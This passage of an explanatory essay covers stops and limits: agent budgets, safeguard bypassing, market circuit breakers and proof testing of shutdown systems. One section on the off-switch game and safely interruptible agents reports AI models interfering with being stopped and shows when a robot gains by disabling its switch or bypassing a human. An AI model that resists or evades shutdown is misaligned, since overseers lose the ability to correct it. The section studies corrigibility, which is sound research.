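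When the agent pauses, the reviewer should first check how much it has done. Suppose the catalogue has 10,000 products. If the agent has finished 9,000 of them for $500, the rest should cost about $56, and an extension is probably worth it. If it has finished 200, the rest would cost about $24,500 at the same rate, so either the agent has a fault or somebody badly misjudged the job. The reviewer should also look at some of the finished pages, because an agent can work quickly on the wrong thing.

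A system can also monitor whether an agent is making progress. Podala Narasimha proposes handing an incident to a person if an agent repeatedly fails to repair the same component, or if a change doesn't improve the problem that prompted it. This would stop an agent that keeps restarting a program when the real problem is a broken database, perhaps long before the agent reached its work limit. It could also interrupt an agent that was about to succeed.

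### Who may raise a limit, and by how much

The process must not be able to raise its own limit, and the person who raises it should know enough about the work to judge whether it is going well. Microsoft requires an administrator's login to change the deletion limit in Entra Connect. Google has a specific permission for setting and lifting spending caps, so a company can let someone use its AI services without letting them remove the cap. For large increases, it helps to involve someone other than the person waiting for the result.

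An extension should be for a stated amount and apply to one run. Podala Narasimha similarly recommends that each approval of an agent's actions cover one exact action and expire, so nobody can use it later for a different one. For the catalogue, the reviewer might allow another $75, a little above the $56 estimate. If the agent needs more than that, the estimate was wrong and the reviewer should look again.

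Somebody who lifts Google's cap can easily leave their team without one, because the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also increase the budget. A team that reaches its $1,000 cap on the 10th and lifts it without increasing the budget has no cap for about three weeks.

Extending a limit automatically defeats its purpose. If the system raises an agent's $500 limit by half every time the agent reaches it, the limit will be almost $29,000 after ten extensions. Nobody checks whether the run is healthy before each extension, so the limit works only as an alert.

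Some tools extend limits automatically, which users may not realise. Google lifts its spending cap at the start of each month and sets the count back to zero. If a faulty program reaches the cap on the 28th and keeps sending requests, it gets a new budget a few days later whether or not anyone has fixed it. Starting a fresh count for each rsync run or each call to Anthropic's software has the same effect. A company can prevent this by adding a latch like the "stopped" entry for the account job.

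A rule can safely raise a limit without human approval if it relies on evidence that the fault could not have produced. For example, the account job might need to close 900 accounts at the end of a quarter. If a separate program confirms from the login records that all 900 are dormant, it could raise that night's limit from 800 to 900. A faulty job with active customers on its list would fail this check, and its limit would stay at 800.

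### The case for a hard stop above the pause

A pause helps only if the pausing mechanism works and the reviewer notices faults. A hard stop at a higher amount of work, with no option to extend it during the run, limits the loss if either fails.

A run also tends to be more likely to be faulty the longer it goes on, because healthy runs finish and faulty ones may not. Suppose the 18 faulty catalogue runs would never end without intervention, and only 1 in 100 of the large healthy runs costs as much as $2,000. If nobody stops any runs before they reach $2,000, about 98% of those that reach it are faulty. Killing one at that point loses about $46 of good work on average, slightly less than the cost of a review.

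This changes if reviewers have already caught most of the faults. If they stopped 80% of the faulty runs at $500, about 90% of the runs that reach $2,000 are faulty, and killing a run at that point costs about $209 on average. Another $50 review would be cheaper if it were reliable.

The hard stop therefore mainly protects against reviews that don't work, for example because the reviewer accepts the same wrong explanation each time or somebody has automated the approvals. This protection is cheap in this example, because fewer than one healthy run in 2,000 reaches the hard stop, so the lost work averages about 84 cents a run.

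Ethereum puts a hard cap on the limits that senders choose for their transactions. Rebuffo and Wahrstätter (2024), in *EIP-7825*, proposed a maximum of 16,777,216 gas per transaction, because a single transaction could otherwise take up the capacity of a whole block, the batch in which the network processes transactions. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) lists the cap as part of an upgrade that, according to Tatum, went live on 3 December 2025. The network rejects any transaction with a higher limit before it runs, whatever the sender's reasons, so larger jobs have to be split up.

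But splitting a job can leave it partly done. Ethereum reverses a failed transaction completely, but if a sender divides a job into five transactions and the third fails, the first two remain in effect.

### Work left half done

The main objection to strict limits in general is that they can leave work half-finished. A shop may be worse off with half its catalogue in a new format than with all of it in the old one. Google's spending cap lets requests in progress finish, but this helps an agent only a little, because its task may take hundreds of requests and the cap can take effect between any two of them.

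One option is to reserve part of the budget for finishing properly. The catalogue agent could stop taking on new products at $450 and use the remaining $50 to complete the current one and list those it hasn't reached. If the company suspects a fault, a separate program could do this instead, since a faulty agent might misuse the money.

The objection is strongest when the limit is so tight that ordinary jobs often reach it. Lowering the agent's limit from $500 to $300 might increase the number of runs that reach it from 60 to 200 in every 1,000. The extra 140 reviews would cost $7,000, while stopping the 18 faulty runs $200 sooner would save $3,600. The lower limit would pay for itself only if it also caught at least two more faulty runs that would each have done $2,000 of damage.

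Some jobs should not stop partway, such as moving customers from one payment system to another when the two can't run side by side. The company should estimate the total work before starting such a job and, if it exceeds the limit, ask for a larger one then, when a refusal would still leave everything as it was.

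## How people and controlled systems react to a stop

A limit that keeps interrupting ordinary work also changes how people behave. If the account job's threshold of 500 halts every quarter-end run, an engineer may start dismissing the alarm, raise the threshold to 1,000, or run the job in batches of 499 to stay under it. Traders may sell sooner because they know where a trading halt begins, and software that learns from rewards may learn to avoid situations where somebody stops it.

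### Why operators stop trusting an alarm

In the earlier example, stopping every time the detector tripped was the cheapest policy, even though 91% of the trips were false. But the engineer who answers the alarms sees them one at a time, and there is about a 15% chance that her first 20 are all false. If they are, she could reasonably suspect that the detector doesn't work.

A person's reaction to a stop can change which detector is best. Over 100,000 runs, the more sensitive detector cost about $22 million in needless stops and missed faults. A less sensitive one might trip on only 80% of faulty runs and 0.1% of healthy ones, and would cost about $42 million, mostly because it would miss 20 faults.

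The sensitive detector is much better if people act on every alarm. But each 1% of alarms they ignore adds about $1.8 million to its cost. If they ignore more than about 11%, the less sensitive detector is cheaper, as long as they act on all of its alarms. They have more reason to act on those, because 80 of the 180 are real.

Nobody can ignore an automatic stop, so people who find it a nuisance have to change or disable it. Raising the threshold leaves some protection in place, but bypassing the stop removes all of it, and colleagues may go on assuming that the stop works.

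### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801, a Boeing 747, hit a hill about three miles from Guam's airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's air traffic controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts them with a sound and an on-screen signal when an aircraft is too low or soon will be, so that they can warn the pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, had intentionally inhibited this system, and that contributed to the accident, according to the official report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000). The report is by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The FAA's page about the crash, *Boeing 747-300*, gives "reliability concerns" as the reason for inhibiting the system.

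The system had been producing nuisance alarms. FAA staff reportedly agreed to restrict it until somebody found a better solution, but they left no record. From February 1995, the warning covered only a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. An evaluation that July noted that the system was inhibited, but new software introduced in April 1996 kept the same setting. The temporary measure had lasted two and a half years when flight 801 crashed much closer in than the ring, where the warning did not operate.

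The controller who had guided the flight towards the airport had a second display with a working low-altitude warning. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the FAA, explains that the two warning systems used different rules. The disabled one compared an aircraft's path with the planned descent to the runway, while the working one used a single minimum altitude for the final approach. Its warning began about six seconds before impact. The controller had stopped monitoring the flight after handing it to the tower, and six seconds would hardly have been enough to warn the crew anyway.

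The NTSB considers the crew's errors the probable cause. The captain did not properly brief or fly the approach, and the other two crew members did not check him effectively. A working warning would have helped only if the controller had noticed it and alerted the crew in time. Still, the FAA had removed one of the few protections that did not depend on the crew recognising their own mistake.

A restriction like this should have an owner and an end date, so it lapses unless somebody renews it. The July 1995 evaluation found the problem, but the warning stayed off because nothing required anyone to turn it back on.

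### How common bypassing is

Germany's social accident insurers surveyed 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals, about the bypassing of machine safeguards. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, which covers 2020 to 2022, respondents estimated that people bypass safeguards on an average of 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily, for particular tasks, on 17.2%. Permanent bypasses are especially dangerous because other workers may not know about them.

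About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, such as a door that stops the machine when it opens. Only 15% said the same about devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63%), setting up (52%) and repair (51%) as the tasks for which people bypass safeguards, so false trips are probably not the main reason. A fitter may need to watch a machine move to find out why it jams, but a door that correctly stops the machine when opened prevents him from doing so. He needs a safe way to do the task, such as a mode in which the machine moves slowly while he holds a switch. A more accurate sensor wouldn't help him. DGUV notes that workers have an incentive to bypass a safeguard when the manufacturer hasn't provided a suitable mode.

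Just over half of respondents knew of a case where a superior was aware of a bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, at least in some circumstances, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Managers probably do influence bypassing, but the same people gave both answers, and someone who sees a lot of bypassing has more chances to notice a manager allowing it.

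These figures are estimates that varied widely. The insurers recruited respondents partly through trade fairs and social media, which may have attracted people especially interested in the subject. Inspecting randomly chosen machines would provide better evidence.

It is also hard to tell whether bypassing has become less common. In 2006 HVBG, then the accident insurers' federation, reported that about 1,000 experts thought it affected at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. The same study, *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), also drew on a detailed investigation of about 200 machines. The later figure of 27.2% is lower, and 57% of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years. However, the later report describes the 2006 result as applying to metalworking machines. If so, the closest later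 figure is the 39.6% for wood and metal companies, and bypassing may not have declined at all.

### How market-wide trading halts work

The threshold for halting trading might affect a share price, because traders know the threshold and can act before the market reaches it. The pressure in a fuel tank, by contrast, doesn't depend on where engineers set the abort threshold.

Stock exchanges use market-wide circuit breakers to stop trading in all shares after a steep fall. According to the financial news site MarketBeat (2020), the American thresholds apply to the fall in a major share index since the previous day's close.

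| Fall in the index | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

The system was introduced after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), a post by an American exchange, says the system triggered only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. It then triggered four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

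A market halt gives traders time to find out whether a fall in prices reflects real news or only other people's selling. The committee that recommended halts after the 1987 crash also wanted exchanges to use them to publicise how many sell orders were waiting, which might attract buyers looking for a bargain.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016, after a severe fall in share prices the year before. According to BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?*, the halts were blamed for feeding panic selling, and China suspended them indefinitely after four days.

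The theory behind that criticism is the "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster as prices near the threshold because they want to get out before trading stops. Suppose a share closed at $100 yesterday and is now at $94. A trader who has to sell today thinks it is equally likely to rise to $96 or fall to $93. If she can sell at either price, she will get $94.50 on average by waiting, so she waits.

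Now suppose trading stops at $93, before she can sell, and she expects to get only $90 when it resumes. Waiting is then worth $93 on average, so she sells immediately at $94. Her sale pushes the price a little closer to the threshold, which gives the next trader more reason to sell.

The same halt can also discourage early selling. If she expects the pause to attract buyers and the price to reopen at $94, waiting is worth $95 and she has no reason to hurry. In this example, she sells early only if she expects a price below $92 after the halt. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy also raises the possibility that traders who know a halt would leave them stuck avoid placing the orders that would trigger it.

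WFE, the trade body for stock exchanges, examined detailed records of trades and quotes around the four American trading halts of March 2020. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. After trading resumed, returns stabilised on average and selling pressure eased. Exchanges operate the halts, so their trade body has an interest in this conclusion.

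*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, a separate study of the same four halts, found more mixed effects. Immediately after the market reopened, prices fluctuated more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and purchases increased, especially of the shares that had fallen most. The study concludes that, on balance, the halts helped to stabilise the market. It also found that exchanges reopened at noticeably different times.

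Earlier research on the magnet effect has produced mixed results. Most of it concerns price limits on individual shares, because market-wide halts are rare. A trader who can't sell one share can sell another, so those results may not apply to market-wide halts.

China's experience is weaker evidence for the magnet effect than it appears. The market was already unstable, and the news that made people sell could have pushed prices through the threshold without any rush to beat the halt. Looking only at days with a halt also exaggerates the effect. If an index that has fallen 6% is equally likely to recover or to fall another point, half of such days never reach the 7% threshold. Leaving those days out makes it look as if an index that gets close to the threshold always goes on to reach it.

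The 2020 studies are limited too, because they cover only four halts, all within ten days of one crisis and each only 15 minutes long. A trader who expects the market to close until the next day has much more to lose by waiting. The magnet effect could therefore be weak at the 7% threshold and strong at the 20% threshold, which the American market did not reach in March 2020.

### The off-switch game

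In tests, some current AI models have interfered with attempts to stop them. Software that pursues a goal can have a reason to do this even without a survival instinct. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't fetch it while switched off, so disabling the switch can help it achieve the goal.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would not disable its off switch. In the game, the robot aims to benefit a human but is uncertain how much a proposed action would benefit her. It can act immediately without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off.

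Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the robot does best by keeping its off switch.

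This works because her decision depends on whether the action is good. If the switch instead went off at random in a fifth of cases, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.2 \times 20 \times e = 8 - 12e$$

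If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 6.8, which is still better than acting. At $e = 1/3$, waiting is worth 4, which is no better than acting. At higher error rates, a robot that works exactly as intended will bypass her. This isn't always bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch.

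The more confident the robot is, the less human error it will accept. Only the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good varies in the table; the payoffs stay at +10 and −20.

| Estimated chance that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Human error rate at which waiting loses its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |
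| 100% | 10 | 0% |

An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. If it estimates a 99% chance that its action is good when the true chance is 80%, it will bypass a human who errs 10% of the time, even though waiting for the human would be worth 6.8 and acting alone only 4.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then often choose badly or ask unnecessarily. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the robot's uncertainty made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

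### What the off-switch game leaves out

The game consists of a single decision and assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the human and that she understands what it proposes to do. For some of their general results, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assumed that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The example with +10 and −20 needs neither of these additional assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors.

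A more serious objection, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise, is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A real robot might disable its switch, find out by other means whether the action is good, and then decide. If it could find out for certain without reducing its payoff, this would be worth the full 8. Waiting for the human is worth 8 − 12$e$, so disabling the switch would be better whenever she makes any mistakes. If she errs 10% of the time, disabling it would still be better as long as the investigation reduced the payoff by less than 1.2.

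Uncertainty about what people want gives a robot a reason to defer to a human only while the human can still tell it something that it can't learn more easily elsewhere. A capable robot may have many other sources, so the incentive could be weakest where people most need the switch to work. Researchers call a version of this problem fully updated deference.

The human may also know less than the robot. Suppose the robot has checked that a database has a backup and is certain that deleting an old copy is worth +10. She hasn't seen the backup, so she would stop the deletion. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0 and bypassing her is worth +10, even though her decision is reasonable given what she knows. The robot could solve the problem by showing her the backup, but only if she has the time and knowledge to check it. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to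 cases where the players lack full information.

### Learning methods that interruptions do not affect

The robot in the off-switch game works out in advance what it would lose if it were stopped. A robot that learns by trial and reward may instead learn from experience to avoid stops, without a model of the switch. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied how to prevent this.

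In one example, a warehouse robot earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Working outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time needed to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still considers the boxes outside more important.

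Orseau and Armstrong's first step is to treat the interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions instead of as an event in its surroundings, like the rain. Whether it still distorts what the robot learns then depends on the learning method. They compared two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a score, $Q$, for each action in each situation. After every step, they move the score towards the reward $r$ plus the score of an action in the next situation, $s'$:

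$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot takes it. Sarsa uses the action the robot takes next, $a_{\text{next}}$, even if a person forced it.

Once the warehouse robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced stop is worth 0. If we ignore $\gamma$, Q-learning gives going outside a score of 1, however often somebody stops the robot. Sarsa gives going outside an average score of 0.5, which is below the 0.6 for sorting. The Q-learning robot therefore keeps going outside, while the Sarsa robot learns to stay in.

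A small change fixes Sarsa. When a person overrides the robot, the update uses an action that the robot's own rule might have chosen instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised learner that can cope with a very wide range of environments, but nobody could build it because it would need unlimited computation.

The proofs for Q-learning and the modified Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other, and a robot that keeps trying every action in each one. If a person always stopped the robot at the same point, it could never learn what happens after that point. The robot must therefore sometimes ignore the stop button, though less and less often over time.

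One schedule that satisfies the proof lets the robot ignore the button with probability $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. The robot makes a new random choice at every step, so it would ignore a button held down for two steps only about 0.5% of the time, and the proof also allows schedules with lower rates. Even so, nobody would accept a lathe whose emergency stop was designed to ignore some presses. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster the robot could become fully obedient without losing the guarantee.

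The main objection is that the result covers too few learning methods. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for AI safety problems, notes that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes helps. These methods directly adjust how likely the software is to take each action, based on the rewards that followed. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether all such methods are easy to fix. Companies commonly use policy-gradient methods to train language models, so a proof about Q-learning is of little help in predicting whether those models will learn to avoid a stop.

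The original result also covers only a single learner. If a person often stops one warehouse robot in a narrow corridor, a second robot may learn to avoid the corridor because the first keeps blocking it, even though nobody has stopped the second. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several robots that learn separately.

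A robot that learns as if it will never be interrupted again has no reason to prepare for an interruption. If its owner shuts it down every night at 2 a.m., it may pick up a heavy load at 1:59. Orseau and Armstrong would like the robot to put the load down before 2 a.m. without trying to avoid the shutdown, and they think this may require a completely different solution.

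## Why an unused stop fails, and how often to test it

A stop can also fail without interference from people or software. On 22 February 1983, the water in the steam generators at Salem 1, a nuclear reactor in New Jersey, fell too low, and the protection system signalled two breakers to open. Opening either one would have cut the power holding up the control rods, dropping them into the core and shutting the reactor down. Neither opened, but an operator who was worried about the falling water tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later.

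Investigators looked into the manual trip and missed that the automatic one had failed. Three days later the automatic trip failed again, and this time 25 seconds passed before the operators used the manual one. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a latch had jammed in both breakers on both days. The manual trip worked because it also used a second release mechanism, which the automatic signal did not reach.

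### Faults that show themselves and faults that stay hidden

The account job runs every night, so if it crashes, somebody finds out by morning. Its emergency stop may go unused for two years. If the stop breaks during that time, nobody notices, because a working stop also does nothing on an ordinary night.

Some faults in a stop have visible effects. A fault that causes a false trip halts the job, and a supervisor that crashes stops sending its heartbeat. Many stops also run automatic self-checks, called diagnostic tests, which detect others. The remaining faults stay hidden until the stop is needed or undergoes a proof test, a periodic test of whether an idle stop still works.

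Suppose a stop develops a fault once in 50 years on average. If the fault is detected at once and the repair takes eight hours, the stop is out of action for about 1/55,000 of the time. If the fault stays hidden until a yearly test, the stop is out of action for about 1% of the time, roughly 550 times as long. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) likewise include only the repair time for a detected fault, but add half the test interval for a hidden one.

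Designers can therefore gain a great deal by making faults easy to notice. At Salem, the automatic release opened the breaker when the release lost power, so a cut wire would have tripped the reactor and been found. The second mechanism needed power to work, so a dead supply could have gone unnoticed. But the automatic release was the one that jammed. *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983), a memo from inside the regulator, attributes over 70% of the known breaker failures to that mechanism, which had a complicated latch and ran hot because it was constantly powered.

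Even a real demand reveals a fault only if somebody checks which part caused the stop. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, give the example of a shutdown valve that two separate systems can close. If both send the signal and the valve closes, it can be hard to tell whether both worked or only one.

### The average chance that a stop is broken

Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which hidden faults occur and $T$ the time between proof tests. If a test finds the stop in working order, the chance that it has broken by time $t$ afterwards is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. The chance rises steadily from zero just after one test to $\lambda T$ just before the next, so the average is

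$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

PFD is the probability of failure on demand. If the failure rate $\lambda$ is 0.02 a year, about two of every 100 stops break each year. With yearly tests, each broken stop stays broken for six months on average. That is one year of lost protection for every 100 years of service, so the average PFD is 0.01. With a test every three years, the average PFD is 0.03.

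IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts stops that are rarely needed into four safety integrity levels (SILs) according to this average. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) lists the ranges. The last column shows the test intervals that would produce them if $\lambda$ were 0.02 a year.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Test interval in the example |
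|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 5 weeks to 1 year |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 4 days to 5 weeks |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 9 hours to 4 days |

Yearly testing gives a value of exactly 0.01, which belongs to SIL 1 and just misses SIL 2. Testing every three years is well inside SIL 1. Testing twice a year would give 0.005, which meets SIL 2 with some margin.

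A company can't reach SIL 3 just by testing the same stop every two weeks, though. According to ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure*, a stop must also meet requirements for its architecture and for how well its makers guard against design errors. The formula covers only random hardware failures, not design errors such as connecting the stop to the wrong valve, which are present from the first day.

### What the yearly test never finds

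The calculation so far assumes that every test is perfect. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that this means the test takes place under the same conditions as a real demand, finds every hidden fault and introduces no new ones, and that repairs leave the equipment as good as new.

Tests in practice are often incomplete. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* notes that testing some parts would destroy them, such as the powder canisters that suppress explosions. Others are unsafe to test or out of reach while the plant is running. For example, it would be unsafe to test the fire detectors on an offshore platform by starting a fire.

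Engineers call the share of hidden faults that a test finds its coverage, $c$. The rest persist until somebody replaces or completely overhauls the stop after a longer time, $L$:

$$\text{PFD}_{\text{avg}} \approx \frac{c\,\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-c)\,\lambda L}{2}$$

If a yearly test finds 80% of the faults and the stop stays in service for 15 years, the average is 0.038, almost four times the figure for a perfect test. Faults that the test can find contribute 0.008, and faults that it doesn't cover contribute 0.03, nearly 80% of the total.

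| Change to the test programme | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| None | 0.038 |
| Test monthly instead of yearly | 0.031 |
| Find 90% of faults instead of 80% | 0.024 |
| Overhaul the stop completely every five years | 0.018 |

Eleven extra tests a year help less than one better test. The risk also grows as the stop ages, which the average doesn't show. In its 15th year, this stop would fail on about 6.6% of demands.

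Coverage of 80% isn't pessimistic, because a test showing only that a valve can move all the way is typically about 70% effective, and possibly much less if the valve has to shut tightly (Valve Magazine, 2017).

### Moving a valve part of the way

Fully closing a plant's main shutdown valve to test it usually stops production, which costs money, and shutting down and restarting carry their own risks. Operators can instead close the valve perhaps 15% of the way and reopen it. This shows whether the valve has stuck open, but not whether it would close fully.

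HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses invented figures for a valve that develops 0.016 hidden faults a year. Partial tests can find 0.009 a year, but the other 0.007 are found only by a full test when the plant shuts down every four years. Without partial tests, the valve's average probability of failing when needed is 0.032. A partial test every three months cuts this to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring it below 0.014, because they would still miss the other faults.

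A company can use this improvement to make the plant safer or to run fewer full tests. With the same figures, it could wait almost nine years between full tests and still have an average of 0.032.

Waiting that long is risky if the estimate of coverage is wrong. Suppose the partial test finds only half the faults the company expects. If the company has kept doing a full test every four years, the average is about 0.024, still better than before it introduced partial tests. If it has stretched the interval to nearly nine years, the average is about 0.051, and the company couldn't tell this from its test records.

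### When a test disables the stop

On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. A separate switch should have closed the valves automatically when the level became too high, but it didn't. More than 250,000 litres of petrol escaped and formed a cloud, which exploded and injured over 40 people.

*Buncefield*, the report on the causes by the British regulators, the COMAH Competent Authority, explains that the switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. The installers seem to have thought the padlock was meant to prevent tampering, and left it off. After the periodic tests, the lever was either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, maintenance tests indicated that the switch worked, but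 the operating staff said otherwise.

More frequent tests would not have helped, because each one could pass and then leave the switch disabled again. Even if the next test always finds such a mistake, testing more often doesn't reduce this risk. If 1 test in 200 leaves a stop disabled until the next test, the stop's average probability of failure rises by 0.005, whatever the interval between tests.

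The stop may also be unavailable during the test itself. If each test takes it out of service for a time $d$ while the process keeps running, the average becomes

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{d}{T}$$

which is lowest when $T = \sqrt{2d/\lambda}$. With $\lambda$ at 0.02 a year and a four-hour test, the best interval is about 78 days and the average is 0.0043. Testing weekly raises it to 0.024, more than twice the 0.0105 for yearly testing. The company could avoid this by pausing the process during the test or having somebody stand by to stop it manually.

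When Salem's owner proposed to test the breakers' second release mechanism every week, Houston warned that somebody might forget to restore the system afterwards, and that during the test a single fault in the protection logic could prevent an automatic trip. He thought testing every 30 days was enough.

Green and Bell recommend recording the condition of the equipment before the tester touches it and again when the tester leaves it. The first record matters because a technician who oils a stiff latch before testing it will not learn whether the stop would have worked without the oil. For the second, a colleague could check that every lever, valve and setting is back in place. Testing duplicate channels on different days also makes it less likely that one tired technician disables them all.

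### How much the interval depends on the data

IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, requires companies to base the test interval on the calculated probability of failure, as Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?* explains. That calculation uses an estimate of the failure rate $\lambda$, so an inaccurate estimate can lead to the wrong interval.

For the Salem breakers, the regulator's staff wanted an average probability of failure of no more than 3 in 100,000. They first treated the two breakers as one system that had failed once in 250 years of reactor operation, which gives a test interval of 2 × 0.00003 / 0.004 years, or about six days. When they instead assumed the breakers failed independently, they got 35 days. With the manufacturer's failure data, they got two and a half years.

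The staff warned that both models might be grossly oversimplified. The longer intervals also look doubtful because the two breakers had just failed together twice, which independent breakers would hardly ever do. The staff chose a test interval of about 30 days, half the previous one, based partly on engineering judgment.

The formula also assumes that demands are rare. HSE limits it to stops that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per proof test. As a rule of thumb, the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. The account job goes badly wrong about once every two years, so yearly tests give a product of 0.5, which is too high, and quarterly tests give about 0.13.

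If demands come more often than tests, a demand usually reveals the fault, and by then the harm has happened. With ten demands a year, yearly tests and $\lambda$ at 0.02 per year, multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure gives one missed trip every ten years. That is too high if somebody repairs the stop after the first missed trip, because the stop breaks only once in 50 years and missed trips will be roughly as rare. For such a stop, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the average probability of failure.

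### How software stops decay

A software stop can fail when the systems around it change, even though its own code doesn't wear out. For example, the account job's emergency stop might log in to a server with its own password and end any program called "close_accounts". If the password expires, the stop can't log in. If an engineer renames the job, the stop finds no program with the old name and exits without an error. The gate can fail in a similar way. If another team builds a web page for closing accounts that writes to the database by a new route, its requests never reach the gate.

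In all three cases the stop's code has not changed since it passed its last test. Knight Capital's limit failed in a similar way after the company moved a counting function and did not test the old code that relied on it.

The formula $\lambda T/2$ is still useful as a rough guide for software. Software faults can stay hidden as long as a jammed latch, and an incomplete test misses them just as easily. But the formula is meant for faults that occur at random moments, and software faults tend to appear when somebody changes something.

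Suppose the company updates its systems on the first of every month, and 1 update in 60 breaks the stop. That is 0.2 faults a year, and with monthly tests the formula gives an average probability of about 0.8% that the stop is broken. If the company tests on the last day of the month, however, each fault lasts almost the whole month, and the average is 1.7%. If it tests on the second, each fault lasts a day, and the average is about 0.06%. Moving the test from the last day to the second makes the stop about 30 times less likely to be broken, without adding any tests.

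The timing matters even more because an update that breaks the stop may also break the job. The job began closing the wrong accounts after an update, which is also when its stop was most likely to have failed. Multiplying the demand rate by the average probability of failure can badly understate the risk, because it treats needing the stop and the stop failing as unrelated. The company should test the stop after each update and before the job next runs.

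The nuclear regulator imposed a similar rule after Salem. According to NRC's *Issue 75*, plants had to test safety equipment after maintenance, before returning it to service. They also had to separately test each way of tripping the reactor, which would have exposed the jammed latch that the manual trip concealed. The account job needs separate tests of the operator's button, the threshold and the database gate for the same reason.

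A software stop should be tested when its own code changes, and also when there is a change to passwords, permissions, program names, network routes or the list of engineers on call, or when the job gains a new way to act. A company that makes 20 changes a day can manage this only with an automatic test, probably one that starts a harmless dummy job and stops it.

Stopping a dummy job is a partial test, like moving a valve 15% of the way. It would reveal an expired password but might not reveal that the real job has been renamed. If the stop develops 0.2 faults a year and the dummy test misses a fifth of them, the missed faults alone give an average probability of failure of about 10% over five years. Stopping the real job every quarter cuts that to 0.5%.

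The company also needs regularly scheduled tests, because some faults occur without anyone making a change. If a password expires after 90 days and somebody renews it only at the yearly test, the stop won't work for 275 days of the year, or 75% of the time. A failure rate doesn't describe this fault, because its date is known in advance. A daily login check would reveal the expired password within a day.

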